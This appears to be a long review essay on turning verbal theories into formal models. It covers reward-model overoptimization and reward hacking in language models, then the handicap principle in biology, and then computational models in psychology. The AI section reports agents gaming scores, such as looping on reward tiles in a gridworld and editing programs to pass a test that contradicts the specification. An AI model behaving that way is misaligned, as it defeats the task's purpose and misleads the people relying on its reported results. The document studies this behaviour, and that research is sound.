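The template is that, in some kind of situation, optimizing an incomplete proxy causes true value to rise and then fall. For language models, the proxy is often a reward model fitted to people's choices between answers, and developers optimize the language model to get high scores from it. The template then suggests four hypotheses:

1. As developers optimize the score harder, answers get better and then worse, while the score keeps rising.
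2. The answers get worse in qualities that the reward model omits.
3. Adding those qualities to the reward, holding them constant or updating the proxy in time prevents the decline.
4. There is no decline if the omitted qualities don't compete with the rewarded ones.

These hypotheses take several conditions from the model: the proxy omits something valuable, that thing competes with what the proxy rewards, the amount of it can still decrease, and optimization goes far enough.

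Other conditions come from what researchers know about language models. A reward model usually misjudges a quality rather than ignoring it, and it may become less reliable as answers move further from those it was trained on. A language model also starts with habits from earlier training and may never try some kinds of answer. The model of the robot includes none of this. It also doesn't identify anything in a language model that corresponds to the budget of 10, or show how much optimization is too much.

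### Measuring the rise and fall

Human judgments are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

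Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, the experimenter adjusts the language model itself. They measured how much they had optimized by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new distribution of answers from the original model's. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

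With d as the square root of this divergence, two curves fitted the gold scores:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures the early gains and β the later damage. If, for example, α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. It falls to 1.16 with 60,000 answers and would return to zero only at around 200 billion.

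In these experiments, gold scores rose and then fell as optimization continued, which confirmed the first hypothesis in this setting. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so they predicted the later result before seeing it.

The fall also counts against the simple explanation that a proxy score is true quality plus independent random noise. If quality and noise were both normally distributed with the same variance, choosing answers with high scores would select partly for luck, and only half of each gain in the proxy would be real. True quality would still rise, so this model never predicts a decline. Gao and colleagues expected the decline to come mainly from the proxy failing on unfamiliar answers. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops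 helping. They noted the resemblance to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes, but they didn't remove a particular quality from the reward and check whether that quality fell.

Larger proxies and more data reduced the damage, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked no better than stopping early. The penalty discourages every kind of change, good or bad, so this result does not test the effect of holding omitted qualities constant. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect, since models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at nearly the same divergence.

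*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length didn't reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. They started from a different toy model, close to the one Marklund and colleagues used for fixed objectives. Each possible answer has a random value drawn from a bell curve, and the agent picks an answer using a limited number of comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted divergence, σ the spread of values and p the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt, the average gain is at most

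σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

This model has no missing attributes. In it, if a proxy makes the best use of the comparisons, extra optimization stops helping but never causes a decline. If every answer is relevant, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by a little under 40 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, recording the peak gold score for each amount of data, M. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 percent, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The experiment therefore clearly supports very slow growth but gives weaker evidence for the square root.

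Both sets of experiments used another reward model, the gold model, in place of human raters. The experiments show what happens when a smaller model imitates a larger one, but they can't reveal mistakes that both the gold model and human raters would make.

### When the missing quality is known

Researchers can test the second and third hypotheses more directly with a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a good answer. A second AI model marks which criteria each answer meets, and training rewards the answer according to the share it meets. Because the criteria are written down, researchers can see what the rubric leaves out.

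*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on incomplete rubrics made answers much longer and increased the number of claims in them, including false ones. More accurate marking alone didn't solve this, because the rubrics didn't penalize some important faults. These results fit the omitted-attribute hypothesis better than the gold-model experiments do.

In medical question answering, a model's rubric score can rise while its answers get worse by physicians' criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that rubric training raised rubric coverage by 17.7 points and lowered scores on physicians' criteria by 8.2, as graded by an AI judge in the same family as the model that supplied the training reward. With a different judge, coverage rose by only 5.5 points and scores on the physicians' criteria fell by 28.1. The directions were the same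 with both judges, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the judge.

The third hypothesis has some support too. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) separates criteria that require something to be present from criteria that require something to be absent. Rewarding coverage alone raised scores on the first kind by 15.0 points and lowered scores on the second by 3.2. When a reward for precision was added, scores on the first kind rose by nearly as much, and scores on the second rose by 5.7. Rewarding the neglected quality removed the decline here, but that doesn't help much when nobody knows which quality the proxy neglects.

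An imperfect reward isn't always harmful. The 2026 paper *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* found that accuracy measures which account for how harmful each error is were better at predicting which reward model would produce the better language model. Judging a proxy therefore requires considering how its errors affect the result of optimization, not just counting them.

### Language models in gridworlds

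A gridworld is a tiny computer game in which an agent moves between squares. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of these games, into text so language models could play them. In some of the games, the agent receives an observed reward, while the experimenter also records a hidden reward that reflects what the designer wanted.

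In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps, but it earns its reward by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, so it can keep earning reward by stepping on and off the same tile. GPT-5-mini did this without any training on the game and got a hidden reward of 12.66. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got 48.42. The prompt didn't state the goal to either model.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. In Boat Race, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models reached an observed reward of about 22, while their hidden reward ended near zero, far below the roughly 50 available for completing laps. Before training, all the models had scored near the minimum on both rewards. Training therefore opened a gap between the two rewards, but it did not produce the rise and fall that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts,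 because the hidden reward started too low to fall much.

In another game, Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut without penalty when no supervisor is present. Training raised the larger models' hidden reward, which reflects the designer's standard. It reached about 10 in two of three runs with 7 billion parameters, and about 25 with 14 billion, though training at that size had not finished. The observed rewards were still higher, at about 25 and 40 respectively. In Distributional Shift, where the two rewards are the same, training worked well.

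Çağatan and Zhao blame failed exploration. The models found a rewarding trick at once and never tried the intended behavior, so training had nothing better to reinforce. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. More detailed feedback on individual steps, a longer memory and a bonus for varied output didn't fix it either. In the model of the robot, exploration never fails, and the robot always reaches the best proxy score. In Boat Race, the trained agents did badly even by the proxy, since completing laps would have earned them more than twice as much observed reward.

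One good score was also misleading. In a game about accepting interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden reward because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

### Reward hacking in current systems

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Recent measurements show that current AI agents do this at widely varying rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that use software tools, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave agents 20 programming tasks, each with five tests. One test in each task contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating.

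| Study | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5) | 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero) |
| *BAITBENCH* | 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) | 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Ozer and Nti | 0% (Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) | 100% (Gemini 3.6 Flash) |

The studies used different models, tasks and definitions, so these numbers can't show whether reward hacking is becoming more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against pooling such rates or inferring an effect of model size from them.

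High rates also don't confirm the first hypothesis, which is about what happens as optimization increases. The closest evidence in these studies comes from two related models. On one tool-use benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6 percent of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9 percent. The difference is suggestive, but it comes from one pair of models, and exploiting the scoring more often is not the same as doing worse work overall.

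Ozer and Nti's experiment tests agents on a sharp conflict between a proxy and a goal, in which a test contradicts the specification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts, always by changing its program to satisfy the bad test, although it had never chosen a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas. The two Claude models never cheated and reported the contradiction in 238 of 240 attempts. Five models did cheat, and in 97 percent of their cheating episodes, two AI judges agreed that the agent had recognized the conflict in its reasoning.

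Ozer and Nti then added an instruction that the specification took priority and that reporting a conflict was acceptable. Cheating fell to zero in 280 attempts across all seven models. This was an exploratory test, but the effect was very large. The robot in the formal model is committed to its proxy whatever its user wants, but this result suggests that the agents were not committed to the test score in that way. The instruction may also have worked by changing what the agents took to be their measure of success, which would fit the formal model's implication that the proxy should be updated. In *BAITBENCH*, by contrast, telling agents to avoid strategies that wouldn't generalize was not a reliable remedy. A general warning leaves agents to work out which shortcuts count, whereas Ozer and Nti's instruction told them how to resolve the exact conflict they would face.

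### What the experiments owe to the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model arguably deserves a good share of the credit because it predicted a fall, not just disappointing gains. Goodhart's law is compatible with either outcome, and the model with random noise wrongly predicts disappointing gains. Their model also predicts that the damage will occur in neglected qualities and that rewarding those qualities will prevent it, and the rubric experiments found both the losses and the remedy.

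The case for giving the formal model very little credit is equally good. Gao and colleagues introduced their work with Goodhart's law, found their curves by trying different formulas, and cited the model as one that produces similar curves. They had also seen optimized models write overlong answers in other experiments. Anyone who had noticed that could have proposed measuring quality as optimization increased, or adding a penalty for padding. The formal model didn't predict the shape of the curves, the effect of more data, the failure to explore, or the power of a single clarifying sentence.

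The verbal claim would probably have prompted the basic experiment on its own. It would not have prompted Aouad and colleagues' comparison of growth curves, because √(log M) growth can't be derived from an adage. Their toy model therefore deserves more credit for its experiment, even though it omits the decline that first made people worry about proxies.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model could gain more support if experiments confirmed its fourth hypothesis, that the decline depends on competition between qualities. None of these experiments deliberately varied that competition. A new experiment could do so by fixing the length of every answer. Each rewarded sentence would then displace another, so the model predicts an earlier decline. If the decline instead comes from answers growing longer than any the reward model was trained on, fixing the length should delay it. The failure of the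 length correction in the 2024 experiments slightly favors the competition explanation, but a correction only discourages length, and those experiments didn't track which qualities the answers lost.

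## Formalizing verbal theories in evolutionary biology

The experiments on proxies left unclear how much credit belonged to the formal model and how much to the earlier adage. Evolutionary biologists have argued about a similar question for decades. Their best-known case is the handicap principle, the claim that animals' signals are honest because they are costly. Biologists rejected it after several models failed to support it, then accepted it after one succeeded. Its critics now say the successful model supported a different idea.

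### A test that only strong males survive

A peacock's train seems to make survival harder. Darwin argued that such a trait can spread if it wins a male enough mates to make up for the danger, but he largely took the females' preference for granted. A weak male would also gain by looking healthy, so it is not obvious why a peahen should trust the train as a sign of health.

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that the peacock's train works as a test. A weak male with a long train will probably die before he can breed, so a male who has survived with one is probably strong. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, stress that Zahavi thought selection favors such signals because they handicap the signaler, not in spite of it, and that he later added that signals have to be wasteful to be reliable.

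The biologist John Maynard Smith objected that a choosy female's sons inherit the burden along with the good genes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all young males are strong and that, without trains, 90 percent of strong males and 70 percent of weak ones survive to breed. With trains, the figures are 60 and 20 percent. A peahen who picks a survivor with a train gets a strong mate 75 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent if she picks one without, so the train is informative, as Zahavi thought. But if offspring simply inherit their father's quality and sons also inherit his train, only 50 percent of her sons will survive, compared with 81 percent of the sons of a trainless male. Her daughters, who grow no train, survive only slightly more often than a trainless male's daughters, at 85 percent compared with 81.

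Maynard Smith thought that verbal arguments could not settle whether the benefit outweighs the burden. Davis and O'Donald built a model in 1976 in which any advantage to choosy females soon disappeared. Zahavi's idea also failed in Maynard Smith's own model of that year, which let daughters inherit their father's quality without his ornament, and in a third model, by Graham Bell. Richard Dawkins remarked that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should produce males with only one leg and one eye. Most biologists concluded that the idea was flawed.

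### From nonsense to textbook

In 1977, Zahavi replied in a two-page letter that his critics' models were too simple. He now suggested that males adjust their displays to their condition, because the same display reduces a weak male's chance of survival more than a strong male's. A weak male would grow a short train rather than die from growing a long one. Penn and Számadó call this condition-dependent signaling and regard it as a separate hypothesis. Zahavi didn't give it a separate name, and other biologists treated it as another version of the handicap.

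The economist Michael Spence had already published nearly the same idea about hiring. Employers can't observe how able an applicant is. If studying is harder for less able people, a degree can reveal ability even if the course taught nothing useful.

Alan Grafen modeled condition-dependent signaling mathematically in 1990. He assumed that males can adjust their displays to their own quality and that a given display harms a worse male more than a better one. In the stable outcome, better males display more and females judge them correctly. Grafen said this vindicated Zahavi's major claims. Maynard Smith apologized publicly to Zahavi at a meeting of the Royal Society, and Dawkins withdrew his objections in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*. The handicap principle became the standard textbook explanation of honest signals.

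### Who has to pay

A small example shows what the critics think went wrong. Suppose females choose the males that signal, being chosen is worth 10 to any male, and a male signals only if he gains by it.

| Cost to a strong male | Cost to a weak male | Strong male's gain | Weak male's gain | Who signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 6 | −2 | Only the strong |
| 0 | 12 | 10 | −2 | Only the strong |
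| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Everyone |
| 12 | 12 | −2 | −2 | Nobody |

In the first row, the signal is both honest and costly, as Zahavi said. But it stays honest when the strong male's cost falls to 0, and would even if signaling itself benefited him. When the cost is 4 for every male, honest males bear the same cost as in the first row, yet females learn nothing from the signal. So a cost to honest signalers is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty, which depends on whether a weak male would lose by cheating.

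The signal can also work when it harms both kinds of male equally. If signaling sets each back by 4 but being chosen is worth only 3 to a weak male, he would lose 1 by signaling, so he doesn't. H. C. J. Godfray's model of begging chicks works this way, because a hungry chick gains more from food than a well-fed one.

Signals can also vary in strength, as begging does. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out the general condition for honesty in such cases. Let B(z) be the benefit to a chick of getting z worms, and let ẑ be the number its parent does best to give a chick that hungry. Begging also has an effect T on the chick's fitness. Honesty is stable if B + T is highest at ẑ, which requires

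T = D − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − …

Here B′(ẑ) is the rate at which the chick would gain from extra food at ẑ, and the omitted terms make ẑ a peak. D is the effect of begging on an honest chick. It can be positive, negative or zero, because it shifts the chick's fitness equally for every z without changing which z is best.

Suppose B is 10z − z². The chick would like five worms, but its parent does best to give three. If begging lowers the chick's payoff by 4 per worm, the chick asks for three and loses 12 by begging. If begging lowers its payoff by 4 only for each worm beyond the third, it still asks for three but loses nothing.

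Grafen's model always gave a positive cost because he added the assumption that signalling has zero cost for the worst males, and the cost rises with quality from there. Penn and Számadó accept that this assumption may be realistic, but it does not keep the signal honest, and it excludes the outcomes in which honest signals have no cost.

The general result is limited because a free allowance would have to be larger for a hungrier chick, whereas a single charge of 4 per worm could keep chicks with different appetites honest. Some natural mechanism would have to adjust the allowance, and rivals sometimes provide one. In a 1985 model by Magnus Enquist, animals can signal that they are strong, and the signal itself does them no harm. A weak animal that bluffs will scare off other weak ones but risks a fight with a strong one, and if that risk is bad enough, it does better to be honest.

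Grafen's model also left Maynard Smith's original objection unanswered. In a companion paper on genetics, Grafen assumed that a male's quality comes from his environment and that females who choose well have more young. Choosy females therefore gained no better genes for their offspring, so the model couldn't be used to compare the benefit of better genes with the burden of the ornament. Nöldeke and Samuelson later found honest signaling in a related model only when the burden of the males' displays did not fall on females.

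### In defense of Zahavi and Grafen

Grafen thought Zahavi had mainly meant condition-dependent signaling all along. Penn and Számadó answer that Zahavi never agreed to this, kept insisting on waste, and gave Grafen's model only one sentence in his book. However, they also quote a later paper in which Zahavi wrote that a reliable signal burdens a cheater more than it burdens an honest individual, which is very close to the condition in the example. Zahavi seems to have held both ideas without separating them, so it is too simple to say that Grafen's model supported someone else's theory.

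Számadó, Zachar and Penn acknowledge in *A general signalling theory* (2025) that some authors have since redefined the handicap principle to match Grafen's model. The principle holds under that definition, so much of the dispute is about terminology. But the terminology affected what biologists measured. Because they believed theory had established the principle, they spent decades measuring how much energy honest signals use, and very few tested whether cheating would do a signaller more harm than good.

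Other defenders were cautious about the evidence. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network to which some of the critics belong, reports that when biologists failed to find the predicted costs, many suspected that the costs existed but nobody had measured them yet. They also doubted that models of a few special situations could overturn a general principle. The second doubt doesn't apply to the 2023 model, which is general. The first is harder to answer, because a defender can give the same reply whenever a study finds no cost.

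The critics also overreach in places. Számadó and his coauthors say that Malte Andersson's experiment, which altered the length of male widowbirds' tails, directly contradicts the principle because it showed that long tails benefit males. But Zahavi never denied that a handicap wins mates. To contradict him, an experiment would have to show that long tails don't reduce survival, or that females would trust long tails just as much if they didn't reduce survival.

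### Runaway selection

The statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher had proposed a different explanation of ornaments, in which they needn't reveal anything. If females come to prefer longer tails for any reason, their sons tend to inherit long tails and their daughters the preference, so the two become genetically associated. When long-tailed males win more mates, the preference spreads along with the tails, which makes long tails even more successful. Fisher thought this would continue until the loss in survival outweighed the gain in mates.

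Russell Lande (1981) and Mark Kirkpatrick (1982) built genetic models that supported the idea, but it remained controversial, partly because it didn't explain why females come to prefer showy males in the first place. A simplified version of Lande's model shows how the idea works. Let t be how far the average tail length exceeds what is best for survival, and p the strength of the females' preference, in units chosen so that the pressures on tails from survival and female choice balance when p = t. In each generation, t changes by G(p − t) and p changes by B(p − t), where G measures the heritable variation in tail length and B the genetic link between tail length and preference.

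If p starts at 5 and t at 0, with G at 0.4 and B at 0.2, the gap between p and t shrinks by 20 percent per generation, and both settle at 10. A different starting preference would lead to a different resting point, so two similar species could end up with very different tails for reasons unrelated to survival. If B is 0.5 instead, the gap grows by 10 percent per generation, and the tails lengthen ever faster. The models therefore confirmed that Fisher's process could work, but only if the genetic link is strong enough, a condition he had not stated.

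They also assumed that being choosy doesn't reduce a female's fitness, but she may lose time or meet more predators while she compares males. If choosiness reduces her fitness even slightly, and by more as p grows, the only resting point left has no preference and no extra tail. A population that would have settled at 10 slowly returns to 0. Pomiankowski, Iwasa and Nee (1991) found that a preference that reduces fitness can last if mutations tend to spoil the ornament more often than they improve it. The verbal story leaves out both the loss of fitness and the mutations, and nothing in it suggests that they would matter so much.

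### Models as tests of verbal logic

Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues (2014), in *Not Just a Theory*, use the term "proof-of-concept model" for a model that tests whether a verbal argument's conclusion follows from its assumptions. People often ask how to test such a model by experiment, which Servedio and colleagues consider a misunderstanding, because the model is itself the test. If the mathematical result differs from the verbal prediction, that form of the verbal hypothesis is wrong.

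One of their examples is W. D. Hamilton's suggestion that animals that stay near their birthplace will evolve to help their neighbors, since their neighbors are probably relatives. Biologists long assumed that staying nearby was enough, until Peter Taylor showed with a simple model in 1992 that it isn't. If an animal helps a neighbor raise two more young where there is no room to spare, two other young, probably also relatives, lose their places. In Taylor's model, the benefit of living among relatives and the harm of competing with them cancel exactly. Helping can still evolve, but only under further conditions, for example on when the young leave home.

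A failed test can also lead to a better hypothesis. Female stalk-eyed flies prefer males with long eyestalks. Some males carry an X chromosome that ends up in more than half of their sperm, so they father few sons. Researchers proposed that long stalks signal a Y chromosome that resists this bias. A model showed that females who chose such males would have lower fitness than females who didn't choose, so the preference would not evolve. The preference could evolve if long stalks were associated with a normal X chromosome, provided the genes for stalk length lay close to the genes that bias the sperm. Researchers then looked for this link and found it.

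A model tests a verbal argument fairly only if its assumptions match the argument's. Servedio and colleagues call the assumptions at the core of a hypothesis critical. They distinguish these from exploratory assumptions, which are worth varying but not central to the hypothesis, and logistical assumptions, which mostly keep the model tractable. The models of 1976 made the critical assumption that a male's display does not depend on his condition. This matched what Zahavi had written in 1975, so the models tested that idea fairly, but their results could not count against the later idea of condition-dependent signaling.

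Passing the test gives only a how-possibly explanation, and only observation can show which assumptions hold in nature. Servedio and colleagues also warn that a model may show that something happens under certain conditions without making clear whether those conditions are common or rare. They think the greatest source of error in what biologists conclude from theory is overgeneralizing from models, especially by people who cite them without reading closely.

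### The story around the equations

Grafen's critics accept most of his derivation but dispute what it means. Otto and Rosales (2019), in *Theory in Service of Narratives in Evolution and Ecology*, argue that such disputes are common. In their account, biologists imagine a chain of causes leading to what they want to explain. They then model the links that look weak, for instance where two forces pull in opposite directions, and interpret the result as part of the larger story.

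Their clearest case is a dispute between Fisher and Sewall Wright in the late 1920s. Most harmful mutations are recessive, meaning one normal copy of the gene largely hides their effects. Fisher thought other genes had evolved to hide these effects. He and Wright modeled this differently but agreed that selection for such genes would be extremely weak. Fisher thought even such weak selection would add up over a long enough time, while Wright thought stronger forces would overwhelm it. They eventually stopped writing to each other, although they agreed about the mathematics.

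In another case, two models seemed to conflict. James Crow and Motoo Kimura found in 1965 that sexual populations adapt faster than asexual ones, because sex can bring together good mutations that arose in different individuals. Three years later, Maynard Smith presented a model in which sex made no difference. Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1974 that the models disagreed because they made different assumptions about population size. In Maynard Smith's infinite population, every combination of genes is present from the start. In a finite population, chance keeps some good mutations apart, and sex speeds adaptation by combining them. Someone who knew only one of the models would have confidently drawn the wrong general conclusion from it.

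Sarah Otto's work shows that a verbal theory can fail to match nature even after a model has corrected it. Organisms with two copies of each gene can hide harmful mutations, but they also carry more of them. Models she developed with colleagues predicted that evolution favors two copies when organisms often mix their genes through sex and one copy when they rarely do. Rough comparisons among brown and green algae didn't show this pattern, so researchers turned to other differences, such as competition for resources.

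### What carries over to arguments about AI

A failed model can discredit a sound idea if people forget which version of the idea it tested. For example, Gallow's finding that random desires create no general bias toward resources counts against the verbal argument about resources only for desires that treat similar outcomes as unrelated. It doesn't refute the argument as a whole, much as the models of 1976 counted only against a fixed handicap.

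People can also take a successful model as support for the wrong idea. Penn and Számadó describe the reasoning behind the revival of the handicap principle as a simple fallacy: handicap models explain honesty by costs, Grafen's model explains honesty by costs, so it must be a handicap model. Someone could likewise argue that dangerous AI systems would keep their options open, and the agents in the power-seeking theorems keep their options open, so the theorems must be about dangerous AI systems.

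One way to catch this mistake is to remove the supposed cause from the model, as with the robot that chose at random, and see whether the result remains. A strong male's signal stays honest even when it costs him nothing, so his cost does not explain the honesty. This check needs no data, and biologists could have made it in 1990.

Biologists could study living peacocks, deer, bowerbirds and widowbirds, measure the costs of their signals, and compare species. Even so, many read Grafen's model as proof of the handicap principle for decades. AI researchers can repeat an experiment on a current system far more easily than anyone can repeat one on wild birds, but they can't yet observe the more capable systems that many of their arguments are about. So if they take a theorem about those systems as support for the wrong idea, they may have to find the mistake in the mathematics.

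## Formalizing verbal theories in psychology

Psychologists turned to formal theory after many published findings failed to replicate when other researchers repeated the studies. Most proposed remedies concerned how psychologists collect and analyze data. Some psychologists also see a theory crisis, arguing that many theories are too loose for anyone to know what would count against them.

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2019), in *A problem in theory*, give the example of testing whether students walk more slowly after a reminder of old age. Whether the students slowed down, sped up or did neither, the result would not contradict any general theory of human behavior. By contrast, when neutrinos appeared to travel faster than light, physicists suspected a mistake because the result conflicted with special relativity, which had explained so much else.

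In *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019) explain how loose theories can produce false findings. They describe a theory that abstract concepts depend on bodily states and movements, so the right movement can activate a concept and influence a person's judgments. One experiment tested whether turning rolls of kitchen paper clockwise makes people more open to new experiences. The theory implies only that some movements affect some judgments, so a positive result supports it, but a negative one may just mean the experimenter picked the wrong movement.

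Suppose psychologists test 100 such effects, of which six are real. If their experiments detect 80 percent of real effects and wrongly report 5 percent of the others, they will find about five real effects and five false ones. If the theory strictly implies its predictions, more of the predicted effects should be real, say 60 in 100. The same experiments would then find 48 real effects and two false ones. A failed test also counts for more against a strict theory. In Oberauer and Lewandowsky's example, it lowers the probability of a strict theory from 50 to 20 percent, but that of a loose theory only from 50 to 48 percent.

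One argument for formalizing verbal theories in psychology is that formal models make the link between theory and prediction strict. Suppose a researcher argues that a theory predicts some effect, records the prediction in advance and then finds the effect. If someone else formalizes the theory and shows that it can't produce that effect, the apparent success becomes evidence against the theory.

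### From "more pizza" to square inches

Guest and Martin (2021), in *How Computational Modeling Can Force Theory Building in Psychological Science*, argue that building a model forces researchers to question intuitions they would otherwise leave unexamined. They illustrate this with a choice between one 18-inch pizza and two 12-inch pizzas. Two pizzas sound like more food than one, and 24 inches sounds like more than 18.

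Guest and Martin describe a path from general ideas to data. Applied to the pizzas, the steps might look like this:

- The framework supplies the general concepts, such as orders and amounts of food.
- The theory makes a claim with those concepts, for example that the better deal is the order with more food.
- The specification makes the claim exact. The amount of food is N × πR², where N is the number of pizzas and R is the radius of each.
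- The implementation carries out the calculation, on paper or in code. The large pizza has an area of about 254 square inches, and the two small ones have about 226 in total.
- The hypothesis is something a person can check, such as that the large pizza weighs more.
- The data are the weights.

If the two small pizzas turn out to weigh more, the researcher has to return to earlier steps in the path. The specification assumed that all the pizzas are equally thick, but the small ones would be the better deal if they were more than 12.5 percent thicker.

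The calculation shows that anyone who expected more food from the small pizzas was probably counting pizzas or adding diameters. But this conclusion depends on defining "more pizza" as a larger area. Someone who mainly wants crust would compare circumferences, which are about 57 inches for the large pizza and 75 for the two small ones combined.

### Panic as a feedback loop

Cognitive theories of panic hold that a person notices a physical sensation, such as a racing heart, and takes it as a sign of danger. The fear makes the heart race faster, which seems to confirm the danger. In *Advancing the Network Theory of Mental Disorders*, Robinaugh, Haslbeck and Waldorp (2019) built a computational model that combines this idea with the network theory, which describes mental disorders as systems of symptoms that reinforce one another.

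Its supplement, *A Detailed Overview of Model Equations*, gives the loop as two equations, which a computer applies minute by minute:

Change in arousal = 0.5 × (threat + disturbance − feedback − arousal)

Change in threat = f(κ × (arousal − 0.25 × escape − λ)) − threat

Threat is how dangerous the person thinks their arousal is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Disturbance covers outside influences such as coffee, and escape is anything the person does to reduce the threat, such as leaving a crowded shop. The function f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When there is no escape, threat tends toward half its maximum at arousal level λ, and κ sets how steeply threat rises around that level. Both λ and κ depend on S, the strength of the person's belief that arousal is dangerous. In ordinary situations, λ is 0.25^S and κ is 20 − 10 × 0.1^S.

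For a person with S at 0.5, λ is 0.5 and κ is about 16.8. If arousal briefly reaches 0.4, threat moves toward about 0.16, which is too low to sustain the arousal, so the arousal fades. If arousal reaches 0.6, threat moves toward 0.84 and drives arousal higher. For a person with S at 0.8, arousal of 0.4 is enough to start this escalation, because threat moves toward 0.78. The same brief rise in arousal can therefore pass unnoticed in one person and start a panic attack in another.

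The verbal loop doesn't explain why an attack ends. With these two equations alone, arousal that has passed the tipping point climbs to nearly 1 and stays there. Robinaugh and colleagues therefore added what they call an auxiliary hypothesis, that the body slowly builds up homeostatic feedback, which lowers arousal after it has been high for a while. With their default values and no escape or further disturbance, arousal that starts at 0.6 (with threat at 0.84) peaks at about 0.83 after four minutes and is below 0.1 after fourteen.

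Other equations describe how beliefs change from day to day. After a day with strong fear, S rises if the person escaped enough and falls by 10 percent if they didn't. Suppose someone with S at 0.5 escapes during an attack in which threat reaches 1. S rises to 0.625, which lowers λ from 0.5 to 0.42, so less arousal can start the next attack. Repeated attacks can lead to panic disorder in this way.

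Not everyone who has an attack develops the disorder. The model allows for this with a second belief, about how much threat the person can tolerate, which has a default value of 0.5. If this belief is above about 0.61, even maximal threat doesn't produce enough escape to raise S, and the attack weakens the belief that arousal is dangerous.

Avoidance works differently from escape because a day without strong fear leaves S unchanged. A person who avoids everything frightening may have fewer attacks but never learns that arousal is harmless. Therapy that exposes people to fear without letting them escape lowers S. Bringing S from 0.9 to below 0.5 would take six days of this therapy.

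Robinaugh and colleagues report that their model accounts for the character of panic attacks, the onset of panic disorder, the success of cognitive behavioral therapy and differences in how prone people are to attacks. *Advancing the network theory of mental disorders* (2024), the later version, tests the theory against five such phenomena and concludes that it can explain the core ones. It also reports that the work exposed shortcomings in theories of panic disorder and gaps in the evidence.

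### One sentence, several models

Paul Smaldino offers ten lessons for modelers in *How to Translate a Verbal Theory Into a Formal Model*. Translation is hard partly because one verbal theory can fit several models that make different predictions. "Arousal increases perceived threat, and perceived threat increases arousal" describes the panic model, but also a model in which threat is simply proportional to arousal. If threat were always 0.8 times arousal, every disturbance would die away. If it were 1.2 times arousal, every disturbance would grow, however small. Neither version has a tipping point that separates a brief rise in arousal from a panic attack, because the tipping point comes from the panic model's S-shaped curve, which isn't in the verbal theory.

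Cognitive dissonance theory, the idea that people often change their beliefs to fit what they have done, has the same problem. In 1976, Harris showed that one way of formalizing a well-known statement of the theory leads to three conflicting consequences, two of which contradict what the theory's proponents expected.

A second model of panic symptoms, in *Bridging the gap between complexity science and clinical practice*, represents one hypothetical patient. In its simulations, persistent avoidance goes along with a growing tendency to expect catastrophe. In the model by Robinaugh and colleagues, a day of successful avoidance leaves that expectation unchanged. Avoidance prevents learning in both models, but a clinician would get different predictions from them about whether an avoidant patient will get worse.

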